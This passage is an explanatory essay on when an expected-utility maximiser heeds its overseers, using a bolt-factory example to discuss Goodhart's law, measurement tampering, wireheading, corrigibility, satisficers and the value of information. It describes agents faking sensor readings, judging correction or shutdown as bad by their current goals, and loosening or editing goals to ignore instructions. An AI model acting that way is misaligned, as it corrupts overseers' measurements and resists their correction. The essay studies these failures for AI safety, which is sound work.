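# When a utility maximiser listens to its overseers and when it ignores them

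## Utility, targets, measurements and signals

A utility maximiser is an agent that gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by how likely it thinks that outcome is. Economists and philosophers use the idea to work out how people ought to choose under uncertainty. AI safety researchers use it as a model of what a very capable machine might be like. One of their worries is that the definition gives no special place to overseers, the people or bodies with the right to inspect, correct or stop the machine. An overseer's objection counts, like any other fact, only as far as it affects how much utility the agent expects.

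### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the calculation with a walk and an umbrella. A walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Taking the umbrella means a dry but encumbered walk whatever the weather, and the walker gives that outcome a utility of 5. Leaving it at home means a wet walk if it rains, with a utility of 0, and a dry, free one if it does not, with a utility of 10. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all outcomes o, of the probability of the outcome given the act times the utility of the outcome:

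EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 5, and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. The same entry reruns the example with utilities of 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The ranking from best to worst has not changed, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, and the advice flips. Knowing the order in which an agent ranks outcomes is therefore not enough to predict what it will do. One also has to know how far apart the outcomes lie. (The unit and the zero point are arbitrary: multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves every choice as it was.)

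Most decision theorists now treat utility in this sense as a measure of preference, so it need not reflect pleasure or self-interest. A person who would rather give money away than spend it on dinners has a utility function that ranks giving higher. A machine without feelings can also have a utility function.

### The bolt factory

Suppose an agent runs a bolt factory, and its utility is the number of sound bolts the factory makes. It buys steel, sets the machines, schedules inspections and answers to a human supervisor. The agent is a small-scale version of the paperclip maximiser, a standard thought experiment in AI safety. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines that agent as one that, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. This definition does not require unlimited computing power, since it covers only the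 actions the agent has evaluated.

This agent's target, the feature of the world that its utility function rewards, is sound bolts. A counter at the end of the line adds one each time something breaks a beam of light, and its reading is the measured value. A cracked bolt also breaks the beam, so the reading and the target can differ even when everyone in the factory is honest and every machine works.

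Buying steel and inspecting batches are sub-goals, which the agent pursues only because they help to produce sound bolts. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), also by Yudkowsky, explains how sub-goals get their value. In its example, someone wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she doesn't. If her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, these probabilities are also the expected utilities of treating her and of not treating her. The utility function covers only her survival and her death, so penicillin is valuable only because it makes her survival more likely. If the person treating her came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, the drug would lose that value even though the utilities had not changed.

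Inspection in the factory works the same way. Inspecting has value to the agent only while the agent believes it leads to more sound bolts, and only to the extent that the gain exceeds what the agent could have achieved by using the time differently. The agent won't keep inspecting out of habit or professional pride, as a human manager might, unless somebody wrote such a motive into its utility function. The same holds for asking the supervisor's opinion.

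### Rewarding the bolts and rewarding the reading

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (Strathern's "target" is the thing people aim at, which in the factory would be the counter's reading.) *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest version, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the true goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. The harm from maximising M depends on the distribution of ξ. The law holds only weakly when ξ is normally distributed, because extreme errors are then very rare. When they are more common, the law can hold so strongly that increasing M damages the goal.

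In that model the discrepancy is given, but an agent with enough control over its surroundings can also create one. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) distinguishes the true utility of a state of the world from the reward the agent observes, and relates them by a function that represents whatever the agent has done to its own sensor. If the agent has rigged the sensor to always report 1, the function returns 1 whatever the state of the world. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) uses "measurement tampering" to mean that an AI system manipulates several measurements at once, so that results look good even though the desired outcome never happens.

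An optimisation process can exploit such a gap without being intelligent. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the best scorers, to evolve an oscillator. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

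How a maximiser responds to the gap depends on which side of it the utility function is on. Three plans for a day in the factory, with invented figures, illustrate this. Stopping the line to inspect reduces output, but it catches a worn die before the die spoils a whole run.

| Plan | Counter's reading | Sound bolts |
|---|---|---|
| Run without stopping | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Stop to inspect batches | 9,000 | 8,900 |
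| Idle the line and feed the counter false pulses | 99,999 | 0 |

An agent whose utility is the number of sound bolts chooses inspection, even though this lowers the reading. If the agent's utility is the reading itself, it chooses to tamper using false pulses. When it can't tamper, this second agent runs the line without stopping, so it looks like a slightly careless version of the first.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) works out when an agent of the second kind would start to tamper. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step as part of what it observes, and it may have access to a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets it rewrite its own observations before they arrive. Let p be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r its average reward if it leaves the box alone. Using the box brings an expected reward of at least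 p, since a working box delivers the maximum of 1 every time. Leaving it alone brings at most p × r + (1 − p), assuming the agent gets the maximum reward if there is no box. The first quantity exceeds the second once p is greater than 1/(2 − r). An agent that averages 0.5 without tampering will therefore tamper by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 by the time it is about 91% sure. A higher r raises the threshold, but it stays below certainty for any r below 1.

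Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion about an agent rewarded for observing that it has reached a goal and about one rewarded for predicting its next observation. Only an agent rewarded for learning about its environment had a reason to leave the box alone most of the time. They argue for these results but don't fully prove them.

As a remedy, Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from everything it has observed and done, and then computes utility from the state of that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, so he believes that they are resting in the kitchen and infers that they are reasonably happy. Because their welfare matters to him, he has a motive to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of it. A factory agent built this way would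 treat the counter as evidence about bolts. False pulses would add nothing to its utility and would deprive it of a useful instrument. Hibbard acknowledges two limits. He shows that the approach works in two examples but gives no general proof, and the designer has to describe "sound bolt" well enough in advance for the description to match something in the model that the agent later learns.

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* argues that an agent can maximise something outside itself even though it has only its own model to go on, so the distinction is not empty. To save her son's life, a mother must imagine him alive, and the imagining happens in her head, but she steers towards a future in which he is alive, not one in which she imagines it. The factory agent likewise computes with a model, and what it steers towards depends on whether its utility function uses the model's entry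 for bolts or its entry for the reading.

### Signals, hearing and heeding

A signal is any observation from outside that could change what the agent does. Examples are the counter's reading and a call from the supervisor to say that the bolts in the last shipment are cracking and the line should stop. A maximiser values a signal only for the better choices it makes possible.

The agent can hear the call, which means receiving and understanding it while staying free to act as it likes, or heed it, which means stopping the line. Hobbes drew a related distinction in Part II of *Leviathan* (1651) between counsel, which comes with reasons based on the recipient's good, and command, which rests only on "the Will of him that sayes it". Modern philosophers put the distinction in terms of reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a theoretical authority, such as a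 doctor giving a diagnosis, provides a reason to believe something, while a practical authority provides a reason to do something. Robert Paul Wolff, whom the entry quotes, held that obedience means doing what someone says because that person says it. Joseph Raz added that a binding directive requires its subject to set aside competing reasons, within the authority's remit. For example, an employee whose manager has assigned a task can't reopen the matter on the ground that another task would be more efficient.

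The formula for expected utility contains only probabilities and utilities, so it has no separate term for the supervisor's call to stop the line. The call can raise the agent's probability that the bolts are cracking. Even an unexplained order can do this, since supervisors seldom stop a line without a reason. The call can also raise the probability that the supervisor will cut the power if the line keeps running. If the agent's utility depends only on sound bolts, the call is not a reason to stop merely because the supervisor made it. The agent may understand the call, but it will obey only when, everything considered, stopping the line is the best way to get sound bolts. A designer could write obedience into the utility function directly, though that brings its own difficulties.

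### Two claims about maximisers

One claim is that a maximiser may accept a lower measured result if reaching it takes less steel, time and attention, which all have other uses. Soares and colleagues similarly observe that a capable agent has every incentive to take an unforeseen solution if it is easier to implement than the intended one. The other claim is that a maximiser may judge that listening to its overseers would lead to a worse outcome. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximises one utility function and learns that its programmers meant to give it another. The agent judges the proposed correction by its current function, which rates the correction as a bad outcome. Clark (2026) makes the same point in *The Veto Variable*. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in an override, the possibility that people will step in lowers how much of the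 goal it can expect to achieve, and this holds for a very wide range of goals. Clark adds that, under certain conditions, an agent that is truly unsure of its goal will prefer to defer.

### How far real systems fit the model

The maximiser in these claims is an idealisation. Fallenstein (2012), in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, compares the perfect reasoner to a Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that no real engine matches but that still teaches something about building one. The case for taking the ideal seriously rests on a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which has three conditions. The agent can rank all its prospects without cycles, its preference between two prospects survives mixing each with the same third one, and no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as though maximising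 the expected value of some utility function. An agent that breaks them can lose money, for instance by paying a penny to swap one option for another and a second penny to swap back. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines a related argument, which concludes that highly capable AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory predicts many real human choices badly, whatever its merits as advice.

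For AI systems, the evidence so far is mixed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes and asked which they preferred. Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its prizes, as the theory requires. On open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

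These findings all concern what models choose when asked. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether the rankings also drive effort. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a utility ranking to each of seven models, and the rankings predicted about 94% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, their work won 76.8% of its comparisons, so they had room to improve and the judges could detect it. The models were not indifferent to the sponsor's cause, since their work got worse when the cause was openly harmful.

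So a utility function can summarise a model's stated choices very well and still fail to predict how hard it works. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, in which case a true maximiser would not have tried harder either. Neither experiment included the strongest systems of late 2026.

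## Why a maximiser may accept a lower measured result for cheaper sub-goals

Suppose the bolt factory can run a shift in two ways. Plan A makes 1,000 sound bolts and uses 300 units of resource, where a unit is a fixed bundle of steel, machine time and electricity. Plan B makes 950 and uses 100. An agent that picks plan B ends the shift with a lower count but may still be maximising its utility. Its utility function may penalise resource use directly. The agent may have a better use for the 200 units it saves. Or its definition of a bolt may be loose enough to include something that takes fewer resources to make.

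### Costs inside the utility function

The simplest explanation is that the designer wrote a utility function that subtracts the resources used. The agent then maximises V(x) − C(x), where x is how much it does, V is the value of the result and C is the value of the resources used. If each bolt and each unit of resource counts for 1, plan A, which makes 1,000 bolts with 300 units, scores 1,000 − 300 = 700. Plan B, which makes 950 bolts with 100 units, scores 950 − 100 = 850, so the agent picks B.

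Where x can vary smoothly, the agent keeps working until the next bit of work would add as much cost as value, V′(x) = C′(x). Economics textbooks such as the one from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong call this the marginal decision rule. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.03/003 Math Tools Review* (2025) applies it to a carmaker that sells q cars at price p and spends q² to make them. Profit is pq − q², which peaks at q = p/2. At a price of 10, the firm makes 5 cars, for a revenue of 50 and a profit of 25. A sixth car would raise revenue to 60 but cut profit to 24, so a manager who watched only revenue would think the firm had stopped too early.

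The maximiser's choice depends on the weight the designer gives to resources. If each unit used counts as a loss of k bolts, plan A is worth 1,000 − 300k and plan B is worth 950 − 100k, so the maximiser prefers B only when k is above 0.25.

### Resources with other uses

Suppose the agent's utility no longer includes resource use and depends only on the total number of sound bolts. Plan B makes 50 fewer bolts but saves 200 units of resources, so it is better only if each saved unit makes more than 50/200 = 0.25 bolts elsewhere. At 0.3 bolts per unit, the saved resources make 60 more bolts and the total is 1,010. At 0.2, they make 40, the total is 990, and the agent picks plan A.

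The threshold is 0.25 in both cases, so the two kinds of agent can be hard to tell apart on an ordinary day, but they differ when the savings have no other use. If the factory closes after this shift and nobody can use the leftover steel, the pure bolt maximiser switches to plan A. An agent with a cost term of 1 per unit still picks B, because using steel lowers its utility whether or not anyone else wants it.

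When the pure maximiser spends a unit here, it loses the bolts that the unit would have made in its best other use. This loss is the opportunity cost. In a problem with a fixed budget, economists measure it with a "shadow price", which is how much more of the thing being maximised one extra unit of budget would bring. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, 40 units of fencing enclose a rectangle of at most 100 units of area, and the shadow price is 5. A 41st unit raises the maximum area to 105.06, close to the 105 that the shadow price predicts.

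Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extends this reasoning to everything an agent owns. Under his "resource balance principle", a rational system divides its resources so that one more unit would add the same expected utility in any part of the system. If an extra unit would add more in one part than in the others, the system can raise its expected utility by moving resources there.

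An agent that maximises total output may accept a lower reading on one production line, as an example with invented figures shows. The first line makes 30√x bolts from x units of resource, the second makes 40√x, and the agent has 2,500 units to divide between them. If it gives 1,600 units to the first line and 900 to the second, each makes 1,200 bolts, for a total of 2,400. If it swaps the two amounts, the first line makes 900 and the second 1,600, for a total of 2,500. One more unit would then add about half a bolt on either line, so shifting more resource between them would not raise the total. A supervisor who monitored only the first line would see its output fall by a quarter and might think it was faulty.

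Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games. The robot would still try to make its search algorithm more efficient, because it would do the work once and benefit for the rest of its life. An agent can therefore economise on inspections as well as steel without being told to value economy.

By definition, a pure maximiser never accepts a lower expected total. If plan A were expected to produce more sound bolts, counting every use of the leftover resources, the agent would choose plan A. It may accept a lower result on one production line, on one shift or on one counter, and bad luck may leave it with fewer bolts than it expected. An observer who sees it settle for less has to find out how it used the resources it saved before concluding anything about its goal.

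### Savings that damage the rest of the plan

A sub-goal that uses fewer resources is worth choosing only if it leaves the rest of the plan intact. If plan B saves resources by skipping lubrication, the agent has to subtract the bolts it will lose when the machine seizes up from what it gains by the saving.

*Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, examines how much an agent loses by taking this kind of care. It describes a paperclip maximiser with a long chain of sub-goals, from bringing matter under its control, through building space probes, down to laying the next 20 sets of rails for a cart of titanium. Each step must not interfere with the goals above it. This might seem to put the maximiser at a disadvantage to an agent that wants resources for their own sake, which can skip the last check, that gathering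 them doesn't interfere with making paperclips.

Arbital replies that the hoarder has nearly as much checking to do. Its rails must not get in the way of its probes either, and an agent that couldn't coordinate its steps couldn't build a factory or even cross a room. Most of the thinking goes into how to build a probe at all, which is the same problem for both agents. Even if the extra checks added 5% to the computation, a sensible maximiser would accept them, because the alternative that needs less computation is a helper that gathers resources and never gives them back.

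The argument is about very capable agents, and Arbital supports it with chess programs. The best chess programs look for the move most likely to win, without separate goals such as guarding the queen or holding the centre competing for control. Arbital also grants that most small choices don't need to be checked against a distant goal, since one can lay rails competently without thinking about titanium. A less capable agent could still misjudge which choices are small, and accept a saving that leads to a larger loss later.

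### When utility is the reading

An agent whose utility is the counter's reading makes the same calculation, but with the reading in place of the number of sound bolts. Suppose the counter covers only the main line, and the saved units would go to a workshop that has no counter. At 0.3 bolts per unit, the agent that values sound bolts picks plan B and gets 1,010 of them. The agent that values the reading picks plan A, because the workshop's bolts don't register and the counter would show 1,000 under plan A but only 950 under plan B. This second agent looks more diligent to an observer who sees only the counter.

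The choice changes again if the agent can produce false pulses, a sub-goal it weighs like any other. Suppose it has 300 units, and each unit spent on tampering yields k false pulses. Plan A uses all 300 units and gives a reading of 1,000. Plan B leaves 200 units for tampering and gives 950 + 200k, which is higher than Plan A's reading once k exceeds 0.25. Spending all 300 units on tampering gives 300k, which is higher than both once k exceeds 9.5. So the agent fakes part of its count when k is between 0.25 and 9.5, and stops making bolts altogether above that.

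In the experiment in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, the agent could move to any state in a toy world without penalty. The world had 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four ways of reporting the reward. The agent that maximised reward always chose a state that falsely reported the highest possible value.

Even an agent that can't tamper will take resources away from whatever its measure leaves out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) about a proxy, a simplified measure that covers only some of the features people value. If every feature uses up part of a limited supply of resources, and an optimiser maximises the proxy, each feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. This happens because any resources used on an unmeasured feature could have increased a measured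 one instead.

In Neth's example, people value happiness and beauty equally but measure only happiness. The best achievable combination is about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives about 4.25 happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for a society that started with 3 of each, but a slight gain for one that started with 2 of each. Maximising a crude measure can therefore still be better than doing nothing.

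Neth compares the loss, about 2.4 here, with the effort of working out the true goal and pursuing it. That effort is worthwhile only if it is smaller than the loss. The people who build the agent face the same kind of choice. They may reasonably install a counter that takes little effort to run and accept somewhat worse results, if they have some idea of how much worse the results will be.

All of this describes an ideal maximiser, and trained agents can behave differently. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small grid world to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal quickly earned a reward of nearly 1. The agents also had three artificial needs that built up over time. Relieving these needs earned extra reward, which could not exceed 0.75 per episode. Metoyer then gave some agents a button that reset all three needs at once.

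On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a way to finish the task that scored more than 0.75, so the best policy was to press the button once or twice and still reach the goal. The agents didn't learn this policy. With the button, their behaviour stayed close to random and they solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

Penalising button presses helped only when the penalty was large enough. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011 or 0.035, depending on how fast the needs grow. With a penalty of 0.01, the trained agents still failed in 17 of 20 runs, although an ideal agent would have finished the task at any penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, they succeeded every time. The easy reward had kept the agents from learning the task, so an agent stuck on an easy sub-goal has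 not necessarily worked out that the sub-goal is worth more.

### Loosely defined targets

A loose definition of the target also leads to cheap results. An agent with a fixed budget gets the most bolts by making the cheapest thing that counts as a bolt, and an agent with a quota spends the least by doing the same. Economists call this correspondence between the two problems duality. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a budget of 4 can produce at most 2, and producing 2 costs at least 4. If the definition of a bolt is "a threaded piece of steel", both agents will make short stubs that can't hold anything together.

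This differs from tampering because the counter works and the stubs do meet the definition. A better definition would prevent the stubs, whereas preventing tampering calls for a design in which the agent can't control its own reward signal, according to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025).

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a capable agent may have a reason to keep its definition of a goal loose. An AI that deals with people will learn what a chocolate bar is, because an accurate concept is more useful to it than an inaccurate one. But if its programmers tell it to make chocolate bars and leave it to complete the definition, it has a motive to choose one that makes the job easy, such as any collection of more than one atom. It may keep a second, accurate concept for talking to people about real chocolate. Armstrong offered this as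 an answer to people who ask why a clever AI would do something its makers didn't intend.

One commenter went further, arguing that an AI can usually change itself more easily than it can change the world, so it has an incentive to edit its goals or stored results until its tasks become easier or disappear. In the extreme case, the drive to save resources would lead it to develop the equivalent of a function for ignoring instructions.

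That conclusion doesn't follow from maximising alone. A bolt maximiser with a settled definition of "bolt" gains no bolts by changing it, because it judges the change by its current definition. Hibbard proved, under some standard assumptions, that agents able to modify their own utility functions will choose not to. The commenter's scenario becomes plausible if the utility function penalises effort and gives little weight to the instructions, or if the definition is not yet settled when the agent begins to act on it.

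Critics of the chocolate bar example object that an AI could understand "chocolate" in every conversation but misunderstand it in its own instructions only if its goals were kept separate from its knowledge. One critic compared this to a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a dashboard button. Somebody could build it, but it would take extra work and nobody has a reason to. A sensible design would let the AI interpret its goal using the same knowledge it uses for everything else, and would have it stop and ask when the goal and that knowledge seemed to conflict.

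Armstrong answered that somebody still has to connect the AI's goals to its knowledge. The programmers can't just tell the AI in English to apply its best understanding of English, because it first needs a mechanism that makes it act on what it is told. The connection is also not enough unless the words in the goal come to mean what people want them to mean. Another participant suggested treating the meaning of "chocolate bar" as a fact settled in the past, which the AI can discover but not influence.

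As the critics say, the example assumes a particular design, so it doesn't show that every intelligent system will choose the easy definition. But their own proposal works only if the AI's goal is connected to its understanding of the word, as they describe, and a fluent understanding doesn't guarantee that connection.

### Agents content with "good enough"

A bolt maximiser that accepts 950 bolts is still maximising, though it can look like it is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing with reference to a level that is good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that satisficing is more than a low-effort approximation to maximising. A satisficer has a range of acceptable outcomes, and its behaviour changes once it reaches that range. The bolt maximiser that picks plan B would go back to plan A if the saved steel lost its value. A satisficer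 that wants at least 900 bolts finds both plans acceptable and needs a further rule to choose between them.

Satisficers appeal to safety researchers because an agent that stops at "enough" seems less likely to go to extremes. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this restraint may not last. His satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. If U is the utility and E stands for expectation, then in general

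E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

because the maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. A satisficer facing a complicated task could therefore turn itself into a maximiser and leave the task to its new self. If it can rewrite itself easily, this may be the least laborious way to reach its level. Armstrong makes an exception for cases in which other agents punish maximisers.

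A commenter objected that a satisficer already sure of reaching its level has no reason to change, but a reader called BruceyB gave an example of a satisficer that does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. Sally knows that she will accept the 9, because it meets her level, so at the start she expects only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one. She could avoid the rewriting by committing in advance to turn down the 9, but she would then be following the same strategy as a maximiser.

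Other objections concern whether "good enough" applies to the expected number of paperclips or the actual number. An agent that wants an expected 9 paperclips will accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 of them, since the expectation is 10. Many people would rather describe a satisficer as an agent whose utility rises up to 9 paperclips and then stays flat. That agent would reject the gamble and take 9 for certain. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and the critic who had argued the point came to agree.

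Bounding an AI's utility doesn't guarantee restraint. *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility in itself, but the AI prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so it may keep using energy and paint to make sure. A rule of accepting any plan with at least a 0.95 chance would let it stop. But that rule also allows a plan with a 0.99999999 chance, and it may allow a plan to become a maximiser.

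In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky distinguishes satisficers from maximisers by what they would build. A satisficer of expected utility approves of building another satisficer, but may also approve of building a maximiser. The paperclip maximiser builds only agents that also value paperclips. These arguments show that a satisficer's rule permits it to become a maximiser, and Sally's case shows that the rule sometimes requires it. They don't show how often a real satisficer would become one, which depends on how it chooses among acceptable options.

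Some later designs prevent this by ruling out too much expected utility as well as too little. Armstrong's *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) describes an agent that keeps its expected utility between a lower and an upper bound. Suppose it must choose between two rewards drawn at random from 0 to 1. Always taking the larger gives 2/3 on average, and choosing blindly gives 1/2. If the bounds are just below and just above 1/2, the agent can choose blindly, but if they are around 2/3, it has to act as a maximiser would. Armstrong thought the design showed something about odd agents but had no direct use.

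A quantilizer, which *Mild optimization* also discusses, picks at random from roughly the best 1% of the outcomes it expects, and is not equally willing to rewrite itself as a maximiser. It may do poorly when good results are very unlikely to begin with. The agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) aim for a result within an interval. They mix a freely chosen action with one that shifts the result in the opposite direction, and avoid maximising in more situations than a satisficer would. With an interval of 900 to 960 bolts, such an agent could not choose plan A alone, however much steel it had to spare, because plan A's 1,000 bolts would be too many.

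## What a signal is worth, and when free information is unwelcome

A maximiser may drop a sub-goal, such as inspecting a batch of bolts, to save resources. To decide, it needs to know how much the inspection would add to its expected utility, leaving aside the resources it uses. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a proof that this amount is never negative, so an agent that maximises expected utility does at least as well on average by waiting for a free signal before it chooses. The proof rests on several conditions, and an agent that violates one of them may prefer not to receive free information.

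### The value of inspecting a batch

Suppose the factory agent must ship or scrap a batch that it thinks has a 0.9 probability of being good. In this invented example, shipping a good batch gains 10, shipping a bad one loses 30, and scrapping gives 0. Shipping without inspection has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, so an agent that can't inspect will ship.

With a perfect inspection, the agent ships the good batches and scraps the bad ones, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after the signal minus that of choosing without it, here 9 − 6 = 3. Decision analysts call the value of a perfect signal the expected value of perfect information, and no other signal about the batch can be worth more.

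Suppose the perfect inspection is replaced with a sensor that is right 80% of the time, whether the batch is good or bad. The table shows how much each reading contributes to the agent's expected utility, weighted by the probability of that reading.

| Sensor's reading | If the agent ships | If the agent scraps |
|---|---|---|
| Good (probability 0.74) | 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 30 = 6.6 | 0 |
| Bad (probability 0.26) | 0.18 × 10 − 0.08 × 30 = −0.6 | 0 |
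| Total | 6.0 | 0 |

An agent without the sensor has to pick a whole column, and the better column totals 6. With the sensor, the agent can pick the better entry in each row, which gives 6.6 + 0 = 6.6. The sensor is therefore worth 0.6, its expected value of sample information. All of that comes from the bad readings, because after a good reading the agent ships, as it would have without the sensor.

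For a sensor with accuracy a, shipping only after a good reading is worth 12a − 3. That beats shipping blind by 12a − 9, which is 1.8 at 90% accuracy and falls to zero at 75%. Shipping pays on average whenever the batch is good with a probability above 0.75. With a 70% sensor, a bad reading lowers the probability only from 0.9 to about 0.79, so the agent ships regardless. The sensor still carries information about the bolts, but it is worth nothing to this agent because no reading changes the choice. (A sensor that was wrong more than 75% of the time would be useful again, since the agent could read it backwards.)

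### Good's theorem

Write P(e) for the probability of a signal e, and EU(a given e) for the expected utility of an act a once the agent has seen e. The theorem is

Σ P(e) × max EU(a given e) ≥ max EU(a)

where the sum runs over every signal the agent might receive and each "max" picks the best available act. The left side is the value of choosing after the signal, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The proof takes four steps.

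1. Let a* be the best act without the signal. The right side is then EU(a*).
2. Whatever signal arrives, a* is still available, so the best act at that point is at least as good: max EU(a given e) ≥ EU(a* given e).
3. Multiply both sides by P(e) and add up over all the signals. The value of choosing after the signal is at least Σ P(e) × EU(a* given e).
4. That sum equals EU(a*), because averaging an act's expected utility over everything the agent might learn gives back its expected utility now.

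The two sides are equal only if some act is best whichever signal arrives, as shipping is with the 70% sensor. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two sides differ only in the order of two operations. An agent that chooses now adds up each act's probability-weighted utilities across the signals and then takes the maximum, whereas an agent that waits takes the maximum for each signal and then adds up the results.

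Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing among tax regimes to maximise total income. It could impose the single regime that is best for the whole United States, or give each state the regime that is best for that state. The tailored scheme produces at least as much income in every state, so it produces at least as much in total.

### Why news can still disappoint

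With the 80% sensor fitted, the agent expects 6.6 before the reading arrives. About a quarter of the time the reading is bad, and the agent's expectation drops to 0. Only bad readings help the agent, because without the sensor it would have shipped those batches and lost about 2.3 on each, on average. A bad reading lowers the agent's expectation because that expectation was too high for this particular batch.

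The agent can't predict whether a reading will raise or lower its probability that the batch is good. A good reading raises it to 0.97 and a bad one lowers it to 0.69, and the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, is the original 0.9.

A signal can also make things worse on a given occasion. Of every 100 batches, the sensor reads 18 good ones as bad, and the agent loses 10 on each by scrapping it. The sensor correctly reads another 8 as bad, and scrapping saves 30 on each. Per 100 batches, the agent loses 180 and saves 240 by following the sensor, a net gain of 0.6 per batch. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about a racing tip, which may mislead. The theorem shows only that listening is no worse in expectation, as judged beforehand.

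### Who proved it first

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957. Suppose that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and evidence. The probability that a horse will win, given only that the champion jockey is riding it, is then as correct as the probability given everything known about the race. Ayer asked why anyone should bet on the second probability rather than the first. Good replied that using more free evidence never lowers the expected utility of the bet and can raise it. He extended this to evidence the agent already has by treating a look at one's own records as another observation.

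Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces both the puzzle and the solution much further back. C. D. Broad and John Maynard Keynes had raised the puzzle by 1921. In 1931 Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, compared two people making the same series of bets, one of whom knew more about the events. She showed that the better-informed bettor's total expected gain is at least as large as the other's. L. J. Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954, and Good acknowledged partial versions in textbooks from the 1960s.

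In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey proved that an agent can expect to do at least as well with a free signal as without it. His two-page note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), was published after Skyrms found it among his papers in 1986. It plots what an agent expects from its best choice against p, the agent's probability for some unknown proposition. Ramsey shows that the curve bends upwards, so a straight line joining two points on it lies above it. A signal replaces p with several possible values that average to p, and the gain from the signal is the height of the line above the curve at p.

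In the factory example, the curve has two straight pieces that meet where p, the probability of a good batch, is 0.75. The best choice is worth 0 below that point and 40p − 30 above it. The 80% sensor moves p from 0.9 to either 0.69 or 0.97. These values are on different pieces of the curve, and the straight line between the two points on the curve is 0.6 above it at p = 0.9, so the sensor is worth 0.6. The 70% sensor moves p to either 0.79 or 0.95, which are both on the same straight piece, so it is worth nothing.

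### Comparing one signal with another

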